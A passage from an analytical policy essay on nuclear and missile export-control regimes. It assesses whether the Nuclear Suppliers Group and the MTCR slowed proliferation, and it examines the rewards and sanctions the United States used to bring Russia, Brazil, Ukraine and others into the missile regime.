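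Pakistan turned to enrichment instead. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had obtained Urenco's designs for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European firms as ordinary industrial goods. As early as 1976, British officials knew Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that also run lifts. A centrifuge plant needs inverters with an unusually high frequency, and the trigger list did not cover them.

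Britain decided to control the inverters itself and asked 11 other governments to do the same. It believed that five of these countries made inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and thought that the other six might (Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy). Officials also listed countries that could make inverters if they wished, among them the Soviet Union, China, India, Brazil and Pakistan itself, but did not approach them. Nine of the 11 governments had subscribed to the group's guidelines, so a single meeting could have reached most of the suppliers Britain was worried about.

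Even so, a working group might not have helped much. British officials avoided the group partly because they did not want the Soviet Union to exploit the issue in Pakistan, and partly because France preferred informal contacts. Both problems came from the group's membership, so more meetings would not have removed them. Pakistan also had working centrifuges by 1978, when the pause had barely begun. Stewart's case is stronger for the years that followed, when Pakistan was expanding its programme and controls on dual-use goods spread slowly and unevenly among suppliers. In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, but the committee's mandate covered only equipment specially designed for nuclear use.

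### Revival after Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought dual-use goods abroad for a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though it belonged to the NPT. The suppliers had already begun meeting again in The Hague that March. Russian officials initially wanted to include large customers such as India, but Moscow agreed to a meeting of existing adherents only.

France had also changed its mind, and by March 1991 it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. It joined the NPT in August 1992. The end of the Cold War had weakened the case for its old policy of keeping apart from the superpowers, and staying outside the treaty now damaged its standing on disarmament. The other members do not seem to have given France anything in return. They had waited until France, which could block them, no longer wanted to.

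At Warsaw in April 1992, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. They also adopted a list of dual-use goods. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's own account of its history, adds that they adopted denial notices and the no-undercut rule for these goods.

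Members also adopted criteria for admitting others. The Hans India's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015) lists the factors they consider, starting with a candidate's ability to supply items on the group's lists, including items in transit. A candidate should also follow the group's guidelines and enforce legally based export controls. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* adds the candidate's record on non-proliferation treaties. Unlike the missile regime's criteria, these explicitly include the ability to supply, though a country with a busy port can meet that criterion through transit alone.

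The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that most of its 48 current members lack a self-sufficient nuclear fuel cycle and are major importers of nuclear goods. Many therefore supply little of the most sensitive technology, although they may still make useful dual-use parts or stop shipments through their territory.

### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Gheorghe gives the fullest case that the cartel worked. She asks why only nine states have nuclear weapons when some analysts predicted 25 or more. Her theory has three kinds of actor. Buyers want either a bomb or the means to build one quickly, which she calls hedging. Suppliers want market share. The great powers, which she calls "thwarters", want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

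When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer who can pick any four of ten suppliers to bid against each other has 210 possible combinations. Competition lowers the price. It also weakens the conditions of sale, because strict suppliers lose contracts.

The great powers can end this competition by organising a cartel. It should stop sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that lack them, and require safeguards on all other nuclear sales. Whether they succeed depends on how many great powers there are and how intense their rivalry is. A single great power can discipline suppliers most easily. Two can do so if their rivalry is mild. Several intense rivals will probably fail, because each may undercut the others and none can easily punish one that breaks the rules.

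To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She used documents from 20 archives, sources in eight languages and dozens of interviews. She then compared the trade with the number of nuclear-armed states in three periods.

| Period | Great powers | Her prediction | Change in nuclear-armed states | The suppliers' group |
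|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | Steep growth | 7 gained | Did not exist |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | Slowdown | 2 gained | Full meetings only until 1977 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Plateau | 1 gained, 1 lost | Regular meetings and a dual-use list |

In the last period, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave its up. Gheorghe also finds that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants collapsed after 1975, and that the few later sales came with strict safeguards. The number of countries seeking a bomb or the means to make one also fell, and by 2014 she counted only Saudi Arabia.

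Her three case studies follow buyers through the market. In the 1950s India invited offers from both sides in the Cold War and let each supplier know about the others. British officials worried that they were "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain gave India the design for its first research reactor. Canada and the United States provided the larger reactor that produced the plutonium for the 1974 test. An American firm contributed to the design of the reprocessing plant.

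South Korea tried to buy nuclear technology later and had less success. It wanted a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw from the sale in return for compensation. Canada then threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up reprocessing, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. American analysts had thought it could have a weapon within ten years.

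This is the best evidence in the study that denial can work, because it shows particular suppliers withdrawing a particular plant. It is weaker evidence for the group itself, whose guidelines were only weeks old, asked only for restraint, and did not apply to contracts already signed. American pressure on each government was the main reason for the withdrawal. It also helped that South Korea needed reactors and finance, which its suppliers could withhold to stop the reprocessing plant.

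Romania complicates the theory. It played Western suppliers off against each other so well that the head of Canada's reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 it bought hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium, from a French firm that offered a lower price and lighter inspections than an American one. France had by then belonged to the suppliers' group for three years. Romanian scientists used the cells to extract a small amount of plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe attributes the end of Romania's ambitions to the tighter controls of the 1990s, but the fall in 1989 of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator behind the programme, might have ended them anyway.

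### How much the count can show

Ten nuclear-armed states are a very small sample. If they had appeared at a constant rate between 1945 and 2014, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of at least seven appearing in the first 30 years. The result also depends on when India is counted as nuclear-armed. Gheorghe counts it from its 1974 test, but some other scholars do not, because India described that test as peaceful. Counting India from its 1998 tests instead changes the counts for the three periods to six, two and a net gain of one, and raises the probability to about 22 percent.

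Three of the seven early cases also have little to do with competition among sellers. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested bombs by the end of 1952, and Gheorghe herself dates the free nuclear market to the 1950s. Excluding them leaves four new nuclear states before 1975 and three after.

The finding that plant sales fell rests on many more observations and is harder to dismiss. But Gheorghe counts whole facilities and leaves out components. Pakistan assembled its enrichment plant from stolen designs and separately purchased parts, so the trade that helped it most is missing from her graphs.

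Her description of the cartel is also stricter than the group's actual rules. She writes that any member can block a transfer, but the IAEA document explains that the group does not decide on licences collectively. She also describes a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants in the 1990s, but Stewart finds that the members could agree only on "exercising restraint", and that the subject stayed on their agenda for much of the next two decades. Members now apply further conditions to such sales. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) cites, for example, a requirement that the buyer have an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

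The largest difficulty for Gheorghe's argument is that she treats 1975–90 as a period of strong regulation, but the full group met in only three of those 16 years. The guidelines stayed in force and sales of whole plants remained rare, which suggests that published rules and pressure from the superpowers could limit such sales without meetings. Purchases of unlisted parts continued during the same years. This pattern supports a narrower claim than hers, that suppliers restrained the sales they had agreed to control while buyers turned to goods outside the agreement.

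The group's effect on proliferation is hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the time. In Gheorghe's own theory, better relations between the superpowers made the cartel possible. Better relations could also have helped the superpowers press their allies, threaten sanctions and enforce the NPT. A fall in proliferation after 1975 would follow from any of these, so we cannot tell from the timing alone how many countries would have built bombs without the group.

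Her book, *Market of Doom* (2026), keeps the same three periods and adds cases. According to its publisher, China and Israel exploited the early competition among suppliers, while Brazil and Iraq later faced disciplined suppliers. The added cases make the account less dependent on India, South Korea and Romania, but they are sorted by the same dates, so they do not separate the cartel's effect from that of the other changes. Iraq is an awkward example of supplier discipline, since its purchases led the members to revive and widen their controls.

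### Other reasons for the slowdown

*Article Review 136* (Early 2020) offers two simpler explanations for Gheorghe's trends. One is that the system of treaties and norms against nuclear weapons grew stronger over time, whichever powers were dominant. The NPT came first, followed by regional nuclear-free zones, the suppliers' group, a test-ban treaty and the 2004 UN resolution on export controls. The other is that suppliers learned from experience. The United States promoted nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s, and it and other suppliers then learned from India's test that such exports could help a country build a bomb. If that lesson lasts, suppliers will not return to their old export practices when great-power rivalry returns.

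In 2020, Early suggested that waiting 10 to 20 years could settle the matter. Gheorghe predicts more proliferation as American dominance gives way to rivalry among several powers, while a stronger treaty system or a lasting lesson would prevent it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from January 2026, also raises Gheorghe's concern that competition among China, Russia and the United States is eroding the cooperation on which non-proliferation has relied.

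*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) also gives the superpowers the central role, but it examines how states came to accept the NPT rather than who sold what. Scholars had described the NPT either as a bargain, in which states give up weapons in return for benefits, or as a cartel that the superpowers impose. Coe and Vaynman combine the two in a game-theoretic model. In the model, some states comply only under coercion, and the superpowers must cooperate to coerce them, because punishment fails if one superpower protects a state that the other is punishing. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most other states comply willingly.

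Suppose, for example, that coercing one state costs the superpowers 5 units a year, that they will spend at most 20 in total, and that 40 states could build a bomb. They can coerce only four, so the other 36 must think the bargain is worth keeping. If ten states became unwilling, coercing them all would cost 50, and enforcement would collapse.

Coe and Vaynman find support for the model in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke its rules. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Their result agrees with Gheorghe's that superpower cooperation was important, but it implies a smaller role for the suppliers' group, because a state that keeps its promise willingly would not try to buy what a cartel would refuse to sell.

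They trace the cooperation to the trouble that early proliferation had caused inside each superpower's alliance. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, thinks this neglects the wider setting. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the point when the Soviet arsenal caught up with the American one. If he is right, the cooperation had causes particular to the Cold War, and other rivals may find it hard to repeat.

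### Centrifuges that need no foreign seller

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, questions whether denying technology can still prevent a country from getting the bomb. He argues that nearly any state can build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the research covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

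Kemp thinks the technical barrier to making centrifuges gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, just when Gheorghe finds that the cartel was closing the market. If countries could already make centrifuges at home, refusals by foreign suppliers cannot be the main reason so few built bombs. Kemp points out that most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build weapons. Good relations with the United States and other states probably mattered more to them than a weapon did.

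Yet determined buyers such as Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea sought centrifuge technology abroad, which suggests that foreign technology saved them time or lowered the risk of failure. Kemp also accepts that a state has to be able to run a research programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their institutions, and he thinks technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse. Denying a state foreign technology may therefore delay a badly organised programme for years but hardly slow a competent one.

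Countries that the group refuses can also supply each other. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) describe a barter in which Pakistan, which had mastered enrichment, traded that technology for North Korean missiles. Barter suited Pakistan because it was short of hard currency. Unnamed officials dated the missile side of the deal to as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its version of North Korea's Nodong missile in April 1998, and that same year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge designs and parts in return.

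Gheorghe treats North Korea and Iran as exceptions that confirm the cartel's strength, since both had to turn to a supplier outside it. This is reasonable for Iran's enrichment programme, but it overlooks North Korea's plutonium. Braun and Chyba report that North Korea began reprocessing in 1989, using fuel from a reactor it had built from published technical literature, apparently modelled on a 1950s British design. The CIA estimated that the country had extracted enough plutonium for at least two weapons before it agreed to freeze the programme in 1994. North Korea had therefore made much of its progress towards a plutonium bomb before Pakistan's centrifuges offered it a second route through enriched uranium.

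Braun and Chyba warned that such networks, if unchecked, would eventually make the export control regimes "moot". Ten years later, Gheorghe's count showed no wave of new nuclear states, so the warning was at least early. The networks had also drawn on the older suppliers, since Khan began with European designs and parts. But the group cannot easily solve the problem by inviting an outside supplier to join when that supplier is also a buyer it wants to refuse, because membership would give the supplier a say over the controls on its own programme. Braun and Chyba wanted tighter controls on supply, but they also wanted governments to increase the benefits of staying in the non-proliferation system and the disadvantages of leaving it.

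## Rewards and penalties that brought new suppliers into the missile regime

Between 1993 and 2001, the members of the missile regime, the MTCR, admitted Argentina, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Ukraine and South Korea. The United States had previously tried to restrain rocket development or rocket sales in all six. The founders, the G7 countries, had joined in 1987 without asking for anything in return. Zaborsky (1997), in *U.S. Missile Nonproliferation Strategy Toward the NIS and China*, attributes this to their similar economies and shared aims. Later entrants increasingly wanted what he calls "side-payments", benefits only loosely connected to missiles. The United States offered such benefits to several of them, and it also had a law to punish firms in countries that stayed outside.

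### Two categories of controlled items

American officials became worried about missiles in developing countries after several events around 1980. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists a South Korean missile test, an Iraqi attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy, India's test of a satellite launcher and a German firm's rocket test in Libya. The G7 governments began secret talks in 1983 and published their guidelines on 16 April 1987.

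Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, quotes Richard Speier, an American negotiator, on why the negotiators set the threshold at 500 kilograms carried for 300 kilometres. A fairly simple nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought someone might use one. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, instead trace the range to the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile that many countries owned. Both explanations could be true, but Speier's is a first-hand account of the talks.

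The members divide controlled items into two categories:

- Category I, where the presumption of denial applies, covers complete rockets and drones that reach the threshold, their main subsystems (such as stages, engines and guidance sets) and the factories that make them. Members have agreed not to export the factories at all until further notice.
- Category II, which members decide case by case, covers less capable systems and a long list of dual-use parts, materials and test equipment.

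After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for its missiles. Such warheads can weigh much less than 500 kilograms. Members therefore extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any size that they believe a buyer intends for weapons of mass destruction. They also began requiring licences for all missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more.

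Category I also includes rockets that launch satellites, because they can carry warheads. In the guidelines, members promise not to impede national space programmes, but only if those programmes could not contribute to delivering nuclear weapons. Few large launchers can meet that condition. A country with a space programme therefore had a strong reason to want better relations with the members, who had good cause to be careful about helping it.

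### From seven members to 35

Most of the regime's early new members were Western countries. Thirteen states joined between August 1990 and June 1993, partly because of what governments had learned about the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) reports that the programme had obtained technology from several Western states. Ireland and New Zealand had little missile industry to control, but they did not want smugglers to use them as transit points.

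Argentina and Hungary brought total membership to 25 at the end of 1993, according to an MTCR statement. Russia, South Africa and Brazil joined in 1995, Ukraine in 1998, South Korea in 2001 and Bulgaria in 2004. India was the 35th member.

New members gain a vote, shared intelligence and advice on enforcement, but no right to buy anything. Ozga notes that American law still required guarantees about the use of missile items from every country except Canada. Other governments were more relaxed because they assumed that a fellow member shared their concern about proliferation, so candidates who expected easier access to technology were often right.

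Brockmann and colleagues counted 13 states that had exported newly made missiles with a range above 280 kilometres since 1987. Eight of them were in the regime by 2021. The other five included China, Iran and North Korea, which have supplied some of the buyers that worry members most.

### How the American sanctions law worked

In 1990 the United States enacted a law that punishes trade in missile technology between countries outside the regime. According to the State Department's explanation, reported in *Missile Technology Sale Draws U.S. Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992), the law applies when someone in a non-member country exports, or tries to export, MTCR equipment or technology that helps another non-member design or make missiles above the threshold. It penalises both the seller and the organisation that receives the goods.

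Scherr describes a sale of Russian engines to India for which the United States penalised the two organisations involved. For two years they could not receive American exports that needed a licence, sell anything to the United States or win American government contracts. Washington could waive the penalties if the parties cancelled the deal. By early 1994 it had used the law six times.

Members are exempt from most of these sanctions, which gave countries a reason to join even if they expected no other benefit. Countries such as Israel obtained a similar exemption by promising the United States that they would follow the guidelines. But the exemption also protects members that break the rules, so the threat of sanctions is weaker once a country has joined and the other members are relying on its promise.

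The law's force also depended on how much business a firm did with Americans. A rocket maker that hoped to launch American satellites had much to lose, while one that sold only to Iran had very little. Other members did not necessarily add their own penalties. Japan, for instance, preferred diplomatic talks to economic sanctions.

### Russia's engines for India

In 1991 the Soviet space-trading organisation Glavkosmos agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen. India said it wanted them to launch weather and communications satellites. The contract was worth about $350 million and included the technology and training to build more engines in India. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) thought the engines alone might sell for only $2 million or $3 million each, so most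 of the money was for knowledge that would have made India a producer.

The United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) on 11 May 1992. Richard Boucher, a State Department spokesman, said that all MTCR members considered the sale inconsistent with the guidelines. He argued that rocket technology was "virtually identical, no matter what the purpose of it is", so governments had to control it by type.

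Sixty scientists, many of them American, disputed the military danger. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) reports their argument that liquid hydrogen cannot be stored in a rocket and that fuelling takes far too long for a weapon. No country had ever used a liquid-hydrogen engine in a ballistic missile. The newspaper Moscow News blamed American aerospace firms that wanted to protect jobs.

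The scientists had a strong case about this engine. Boucher's reply makes some sense as a rule for a group, since members who judged each engine by its stated purpose would find it easy to approve their own firms' sales. But the rule also protected the members' launch businesses. Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that dropping the contract would remove a potential competitor to both Russia and the United States.

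Despite sanctions, Russia kept the contract for 14 months, until the Clinton administration raised both the penalty and the reward. In June 1993 American officials threatened further sanctions and held out the prospect of "billions" in space contracts if Russia gave way. On 15 July the two governments agreed that Russia would freeze the sale and renegotiate it so that India received some engines without the know-how to make them. Russia would also bring its export controls up to the MTCR's standard and seek membership.

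### What Russia received

Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed the main agreements on 2 September 1993, including one in which Russia promised to follow the regime's standards in its missile exports. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Missile Export Controls Agreement* (1993) says the July settlement cleared the way for wider cooperation in space. An American official who briefed reporters on the day of the signing put the missile promise "at the head of the list" of what the two sides had signed, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993).

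A second agreement let Russia launch American-built commercial satellites. According to Zaborsky, it allowed nine launches to geostationary orbit by the end of 2000, at prices within 7.5 percent of those Western companies charged. The United States could offer this because it controlled where American satellites went. A rocket is of little commercial use without a satellite to carry, so control over satellites gave the United States influence over a seller of rockets.

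The third benefit was work on what became the International Space Station. The United States promised $400 million over four years, including $100 million for the first year. The money would pay for the use of Russia's Mir space station and for scientific modules and experiments.

Koptev explained the choice to the parliamentary hearing by comparing expected income, about $600 million from cooperation with the Americans and $350 million from India. Some analysts warned that India might claim up to $500 million in compensation. If Russia had cancelled the contract outright and paid that much, it would have been left with $100 million, less than the $350 million expected from India. Russia renegotiated the contract instead, which kept some of India's business and reduced the risk of such a claim.

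The $400 million bought the United States space services as well as Russian restraint, so the restraint itself cost less than the full sum. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station* reports that NASA expected the use of Mir to cut up to two years from the station's schedule. Washington might have wanted some of those services even if Russia had never dealt with India. This probably made the bargain easier to keep than a plain payment for refusing sales. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Space Deal Fails to Satisfy Russia* reports that Koptev was still dissatisfied in 1994 and said he would have liked four times as much.

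In January 1996 the two governments raised the launch quota to between 16 and 20 and let Russian prices fall up to 15 percent below Western ones. Mizin (1998), in *Russia's Missile Industry and U.S. Nonproliferation Options*, cites Koptev's figure of $700–800 million in Russian income from launch services in 1997 alone, which he attributes partly to the new quota. By that figure, access to the launch market became worth far more than the Indian contract.

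Mizin, a lawyer at the Russian foreign ministry, also gives a reason to doubt that money explains everything. Russia adopted its first missile control list in January 1993, six months before the settlement, when its new government was trying to win respect abroad. Zaborsky thinks Russia wanted membership mainly to make sure the regime was not aimed at it. The American offer seems to have decided the dispute over the engines, but Russia might eventually have joined for less.

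India got a contract for seven engines but no technology. An Indian minister announced a first batch of four with an option on three more, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. Indian space scientists had claimed the previous September that Russian colleagues had already given them drawings of the engine. If so, some of the know-how had reached India before the settlement.

### Russian exports after 1995

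Russia entered the regime in August 1995. That December, American media alleged that Russian missile guidance parts had reached Iraq, and in February 1997 the United States warned Russia about missile technology for Iran. Russian and Western media also reported that Armenia had illegally received eight Scud launchers and 24 missiles from Russia in the spring of 1996. As a member, Russia was exempt from most of the sanctions the United States had used against Glavkosmos.

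Zaborsky concluded that the rewards had been too weak and the threats too mild. Mizin, who was more favourable to Moscow, wrote that the Russian government had not knowingly approved any major forbidden export since it introduced missile controls, and he blamed individual managers and private companies. But Zaborsky cites reports that Chernomyrdin himself had approved the Armenian shipments. Both agree that sensitive goods were leaving Russia.

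Mizin's description of the industry helps explain why. About a million people worked in Russian missile manufacturing, including suppliers and support staff. Large firms such as Khrunichev and Energia had joint ventures with Lockheed and Boeing and earned money from satellite launches. A smaller group of firms, which he calls "pariahs", made parts far from Moscow and had almost no foreign partners. These firms were the most tempted to sell to Iran, and little of the American business reached them.

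The United States had thus given a reason to comply to the Russian state and its leading companies, but not to the firms most likely to cheat. Mizin proposed strengthening export-control agencies, educating firms better about the rules, and widening participation in international launch projects.

### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Argentina had less to sell than Russia, and the members wanted it to stop building the Condor II as well as to control exports. The missile programme was already in trouble, which NTI attributes to the collapse of a funding arrangement that had relied on Iraq and to the MTCR, which impeded the flow of expertise and cash. President Carlos Menem cancelled the development contract, and in early 1993 his government agreed to hand most of the missile's components to the United States for destruction.

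This was politically awkward at home, where air force officers wanted to keep the missile. *Ballistic, Cruise Missile, and Missile Defense Systems* (*The Nonproliferation Review*, 1994) records that when some parts went to Spain, Argentina's defence minister said the purpose was to see whether they had peaceful uses. By September a new defence minister, Oscar Camilión, was calling the dismantling "all finished". The Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reports that Argentina wanted the right to buy sensitive American technology in return. The United States did transfer computer and nuclear technology as the programme ended.

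Brazil got better terms. It had built the Sonda family of research rockets, at first with American help, and was using the same technology for a satellite launcher, the VLS. Two Brazilian firms were also developing ballistic missiles from that technology. One planned missile, the SS-300, would have carried 1,000 kilograms for 300 kilometres, well above the MTCR threshold. Bowen (1996), in *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR*, describes how the members cut off technology for the launcher. For example, the European launch company Arianespace hoped to win a Brazilian contract by offering rocket motors and the means to make them, but the United States persuaded France to block the offer.

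Brazil moved its space programme under civilian control in 1994 and passed an export control law on 5 October 1995. The regime's members admitted Brazil six days later, on condition that it had ended its SS missile programme. Brazil kept the VLS. The Clinton administration had found that Russia had transferred missile technology to Brazil, but it waived the sanctions required by US law to get Brazil to join.

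The United States was stricter with South Africa. In July 1989 the country tested a "booster rocket" that revealed a missile programme similar to Israel's, according to NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview*. Washington imposed sanctions on the state arms company, Armscor, in September 1991. In October 1994 South Africa agreed to end its missile and space launcher programmes. The State Department (1994) announced that South Africa could still temporarily import foreign launchers for particular satellite launches.

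The American government committed $500,000 to help demolish a South African rocket-motor test site, according to NTI (2011). The larger reward was trade. Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports* describes the "payoff" as access to high-technology and military markets. South Africa joined the missile regime in September 1995.

### Ukraine and South Korea

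Ukraine had inherited a large part of the Soviet missile industry, including the factories that made the Zenit launcher. In 1994 it promised the United States that it would export according to MTCR standards. An agreement in February 1996 allowed Ukraine to launch up to five geostationary satellites by the end of 2001, and allotted 11 more launches to Sea Launch, a venture with American, Russian and Norwegian firms that planned to fly Ukrainian rockets from a platform in the Pacific.

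The United States also wanted Ukraine to give up its ballistic missile programme before it joined the regime. President Leonid Kuchma refused in May 1997, insisting on the right to make and test missiles with a range of up to 500 kilometres. Ukrainian officials argued, publicly or to Zaborsky, that their country had won its space contracts as a non-member and would gain little more by joining. Ukraine could in theory lose more than $1 billion in American aid if it sold missiles to Libya, as press reports alleged it had agreed to do. But Kyiv did not take the threat seriously, because it had seen how reluctant Washington was to punish Russia and China.

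Ukraine nevertheless joined in 1998. Twenty years later Spector still listed it as possibly holding missiles above the threshold, so it does not seem to have surrendered all of them, as American officials had wanted it to. Washington had already used up much of what it could offer for membership when it granted the launches in return for a promise.

South Korea's bargain was more about its own missiles than its exports. A 1979 agreement with the United States limited their range. When South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001, the two governments replaced that agreement with one that allowed longer ranges but kept South Korean missiles below the MTCR threshold. *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk* (Davenport and Kim, 2021) describes how the United States loosened these limits from 2012 onwards and, in May 2021, agreed to end them.

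| Country and year of entry | Capability | Demand made | Reward | Penalty threatened or imposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1993 | Condor II missile | Dismantle it and surrender the parts | American computer and nuclear technology | Continued denial of technology | Missile programme ended |
| Brazil, 1995 | Research rockets, a satellite launcher and planned missiles | End the SS missiles and control exports | Better access to launcher technology, and a sanctions waiver | Continued embargo on the launcher | Missiles ended, launcher kept |
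| South Africa, 1995 | Missiles based on Israeli designs, and a launcher | End both programmes | Access to high-technology markets, and help with demolition | Sanctions on Armscor from 1991 | Both programmes ended |
| Ukraine, 1998 | Large ex-Soviet missile and launcher industry | Control exports and give up ballistic missiles | Satellite launches and a role in Sea Launch | Possible loss of American aid | Promised controls in 1994, resisted giving up missiles |
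| South Korea, 2001 | Its own ballistic missiles | Stay below the MTCR threshold | Longer ranges than the 1979 agreement allowed | None reported | Accepted limits, which ended in 2021 |

### Whether new members had to give up their missiles

The MTCR's guidelines govern exports and do not forbid members to own missiles. The demand that candidates give up their missiles came mainly from the United States. According to Pikayev (2001), American policy allowed only Russia and China to join while keeping missiles with a range of more than 300 kilometres. The founders included the United States, Britain and France, which all kept their long-range nuclear missiles.

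There was a practical argument for the demand. A government can break a promise to refuse sales, and a poor firm can evade its government's controls, as happened in Russia. A country that has destroyed the missile and the factory has much less to sell. Once the Condor II no longer existed, members applying the admission rule described earlier had less need to estimate how reliably Argentina would refuse to export it.

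The same demand to disarm made joining hardest for countries with large missile industries, whose exports mattered most. Argentina could accept it because it had lost its main source of money for the missile and much of its reason for wanting it. Ukraine had a working industry and could make deals directly with Washington instead. If the group had insisted on disarmament in every case, it would have admitted only the countries with the least to export.

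The United States did not apply its policy evenly. According to an overview by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), some analysts complained that Brazil kept its satellite launcher, the VLS, while South Africa had to end a similar programme. They feared that the VLS could hide work on an intercontinental missile. India joined the regime in 2016 without giving up its long-range missiles. A candidate could reasonably conclude that the terms depended on its bargaining power and its relations with Washington.

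### Evidence that the regime slowed missile programmes

Spector argued in 2018 that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". He listed as successes the end of the Condor II, Taiwan's satellite launcher, Brazil's missiles and South Africa's programme. He also included the missiles that several Eastern European states destroyed and Libya's promise in 2003 to eliminate its own. He counted ten states with both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles. A smaller group had such missiles without the weapons, and the great majority had neither.

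Spector credited other causes as well as the regime. Several governments had changed, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and many states wanted closer economic and security ties with the West. Some had also given up nuclear weapons, which made long-range missiles less useful to them. In his account, the MTCR gave diplomats a standard to press for when such opportunities arose.

Even so, the list should be discounted somewhat. It includes the agreement that held South Korea's missiles to a range of less than 300 kilometres, a limit that no longer exists. It also includes slowing India's long-range rockets in the 1990s, although India had tested a missile with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 kilometres by the time he wrote. Such a delay may still have been worthwhile, but it is a smaller achievement than ending a programme.

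Brazil offers better evidence that denial itself had an effect, because specific shortages held up its launcher. A 1992 US Defense Department study found that the VLS programme particularly lacked navigation and control technology. Furniss, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes the Brazilian colonel who managed the VLS as saying that his team had to buy parts on the international black market. But Brazil had originally planned to launch the rocket in 1985, two years before the G7 announced the regime, so the embargo prolonged a delay that other problems had started.

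The Condor II project lost foreign expertise after 1987, but it also lost its Iraqi funding, and Argentina's relations with Brazil improved at about the same time. Any of these could have ended a costly project, so the case supports Spector's view that the regime was one cause among several. It also supports the idea that denying exports works best when the buyer has begun to doubt whether the weapon is worth having.

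Buyers that faced serious threats and had suppliers outside the regime, including Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, continued to expand their missile forces. In December 1996 a panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, criticised an American intelligence estimate of future missile threats for putting "too much of a burden" on the MTCR as a means of limiting the flow of technology (quoted in Bowen 1997).

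Alberque and Wright are more pessimistic than Spector. By their count, three states had cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 states and one armed group had them by 2021. They credit the regime with delaying the spread of missiles and raising costs, but conclude that it "has failed to substantially resolve the concerns that it was created to address". The disagreement is partly about what to count. Spector was concerned about missiles in states that also had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, while Alberque and Wright counted cruise missiles regardless of warhead, so the regime could do fairly well by Spector's measure and still do badly by theirs.

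### When membership helps a rocket programme

Another objection is that admission can help a country build the rockets that worried the other members. The embargo on Brazil had nearly halted its VLS launcher by the early 1990s. Bowen expected membership to let Brazil import the technology it needed to finish the launcher, and he named British and French firms that might provide guidance equipment. A Brazilian official had already said that membership would make German help possible.

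The members had some protection against misuse. They could still refuse individual licences, Brazil had ended its ballistic missile projects, and its new law let the government punish firms that exported without permission. Bowen judged that Brazil posed less of a threat than before. But engineers who have learned how to steer a rocket keep that knowledge, and a later government could use it for a missile.

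Letting Brazil have a satellite launcher in exchange for ending its missiles was probably better than keeping the US embargo and leaving Brazil outside the regime, provided that members continued to watch what it did with the technology. Outside the regime, Brazil would have had more reason to keep buying from non-members and smugglers, and no commitment to restrain its own exports.

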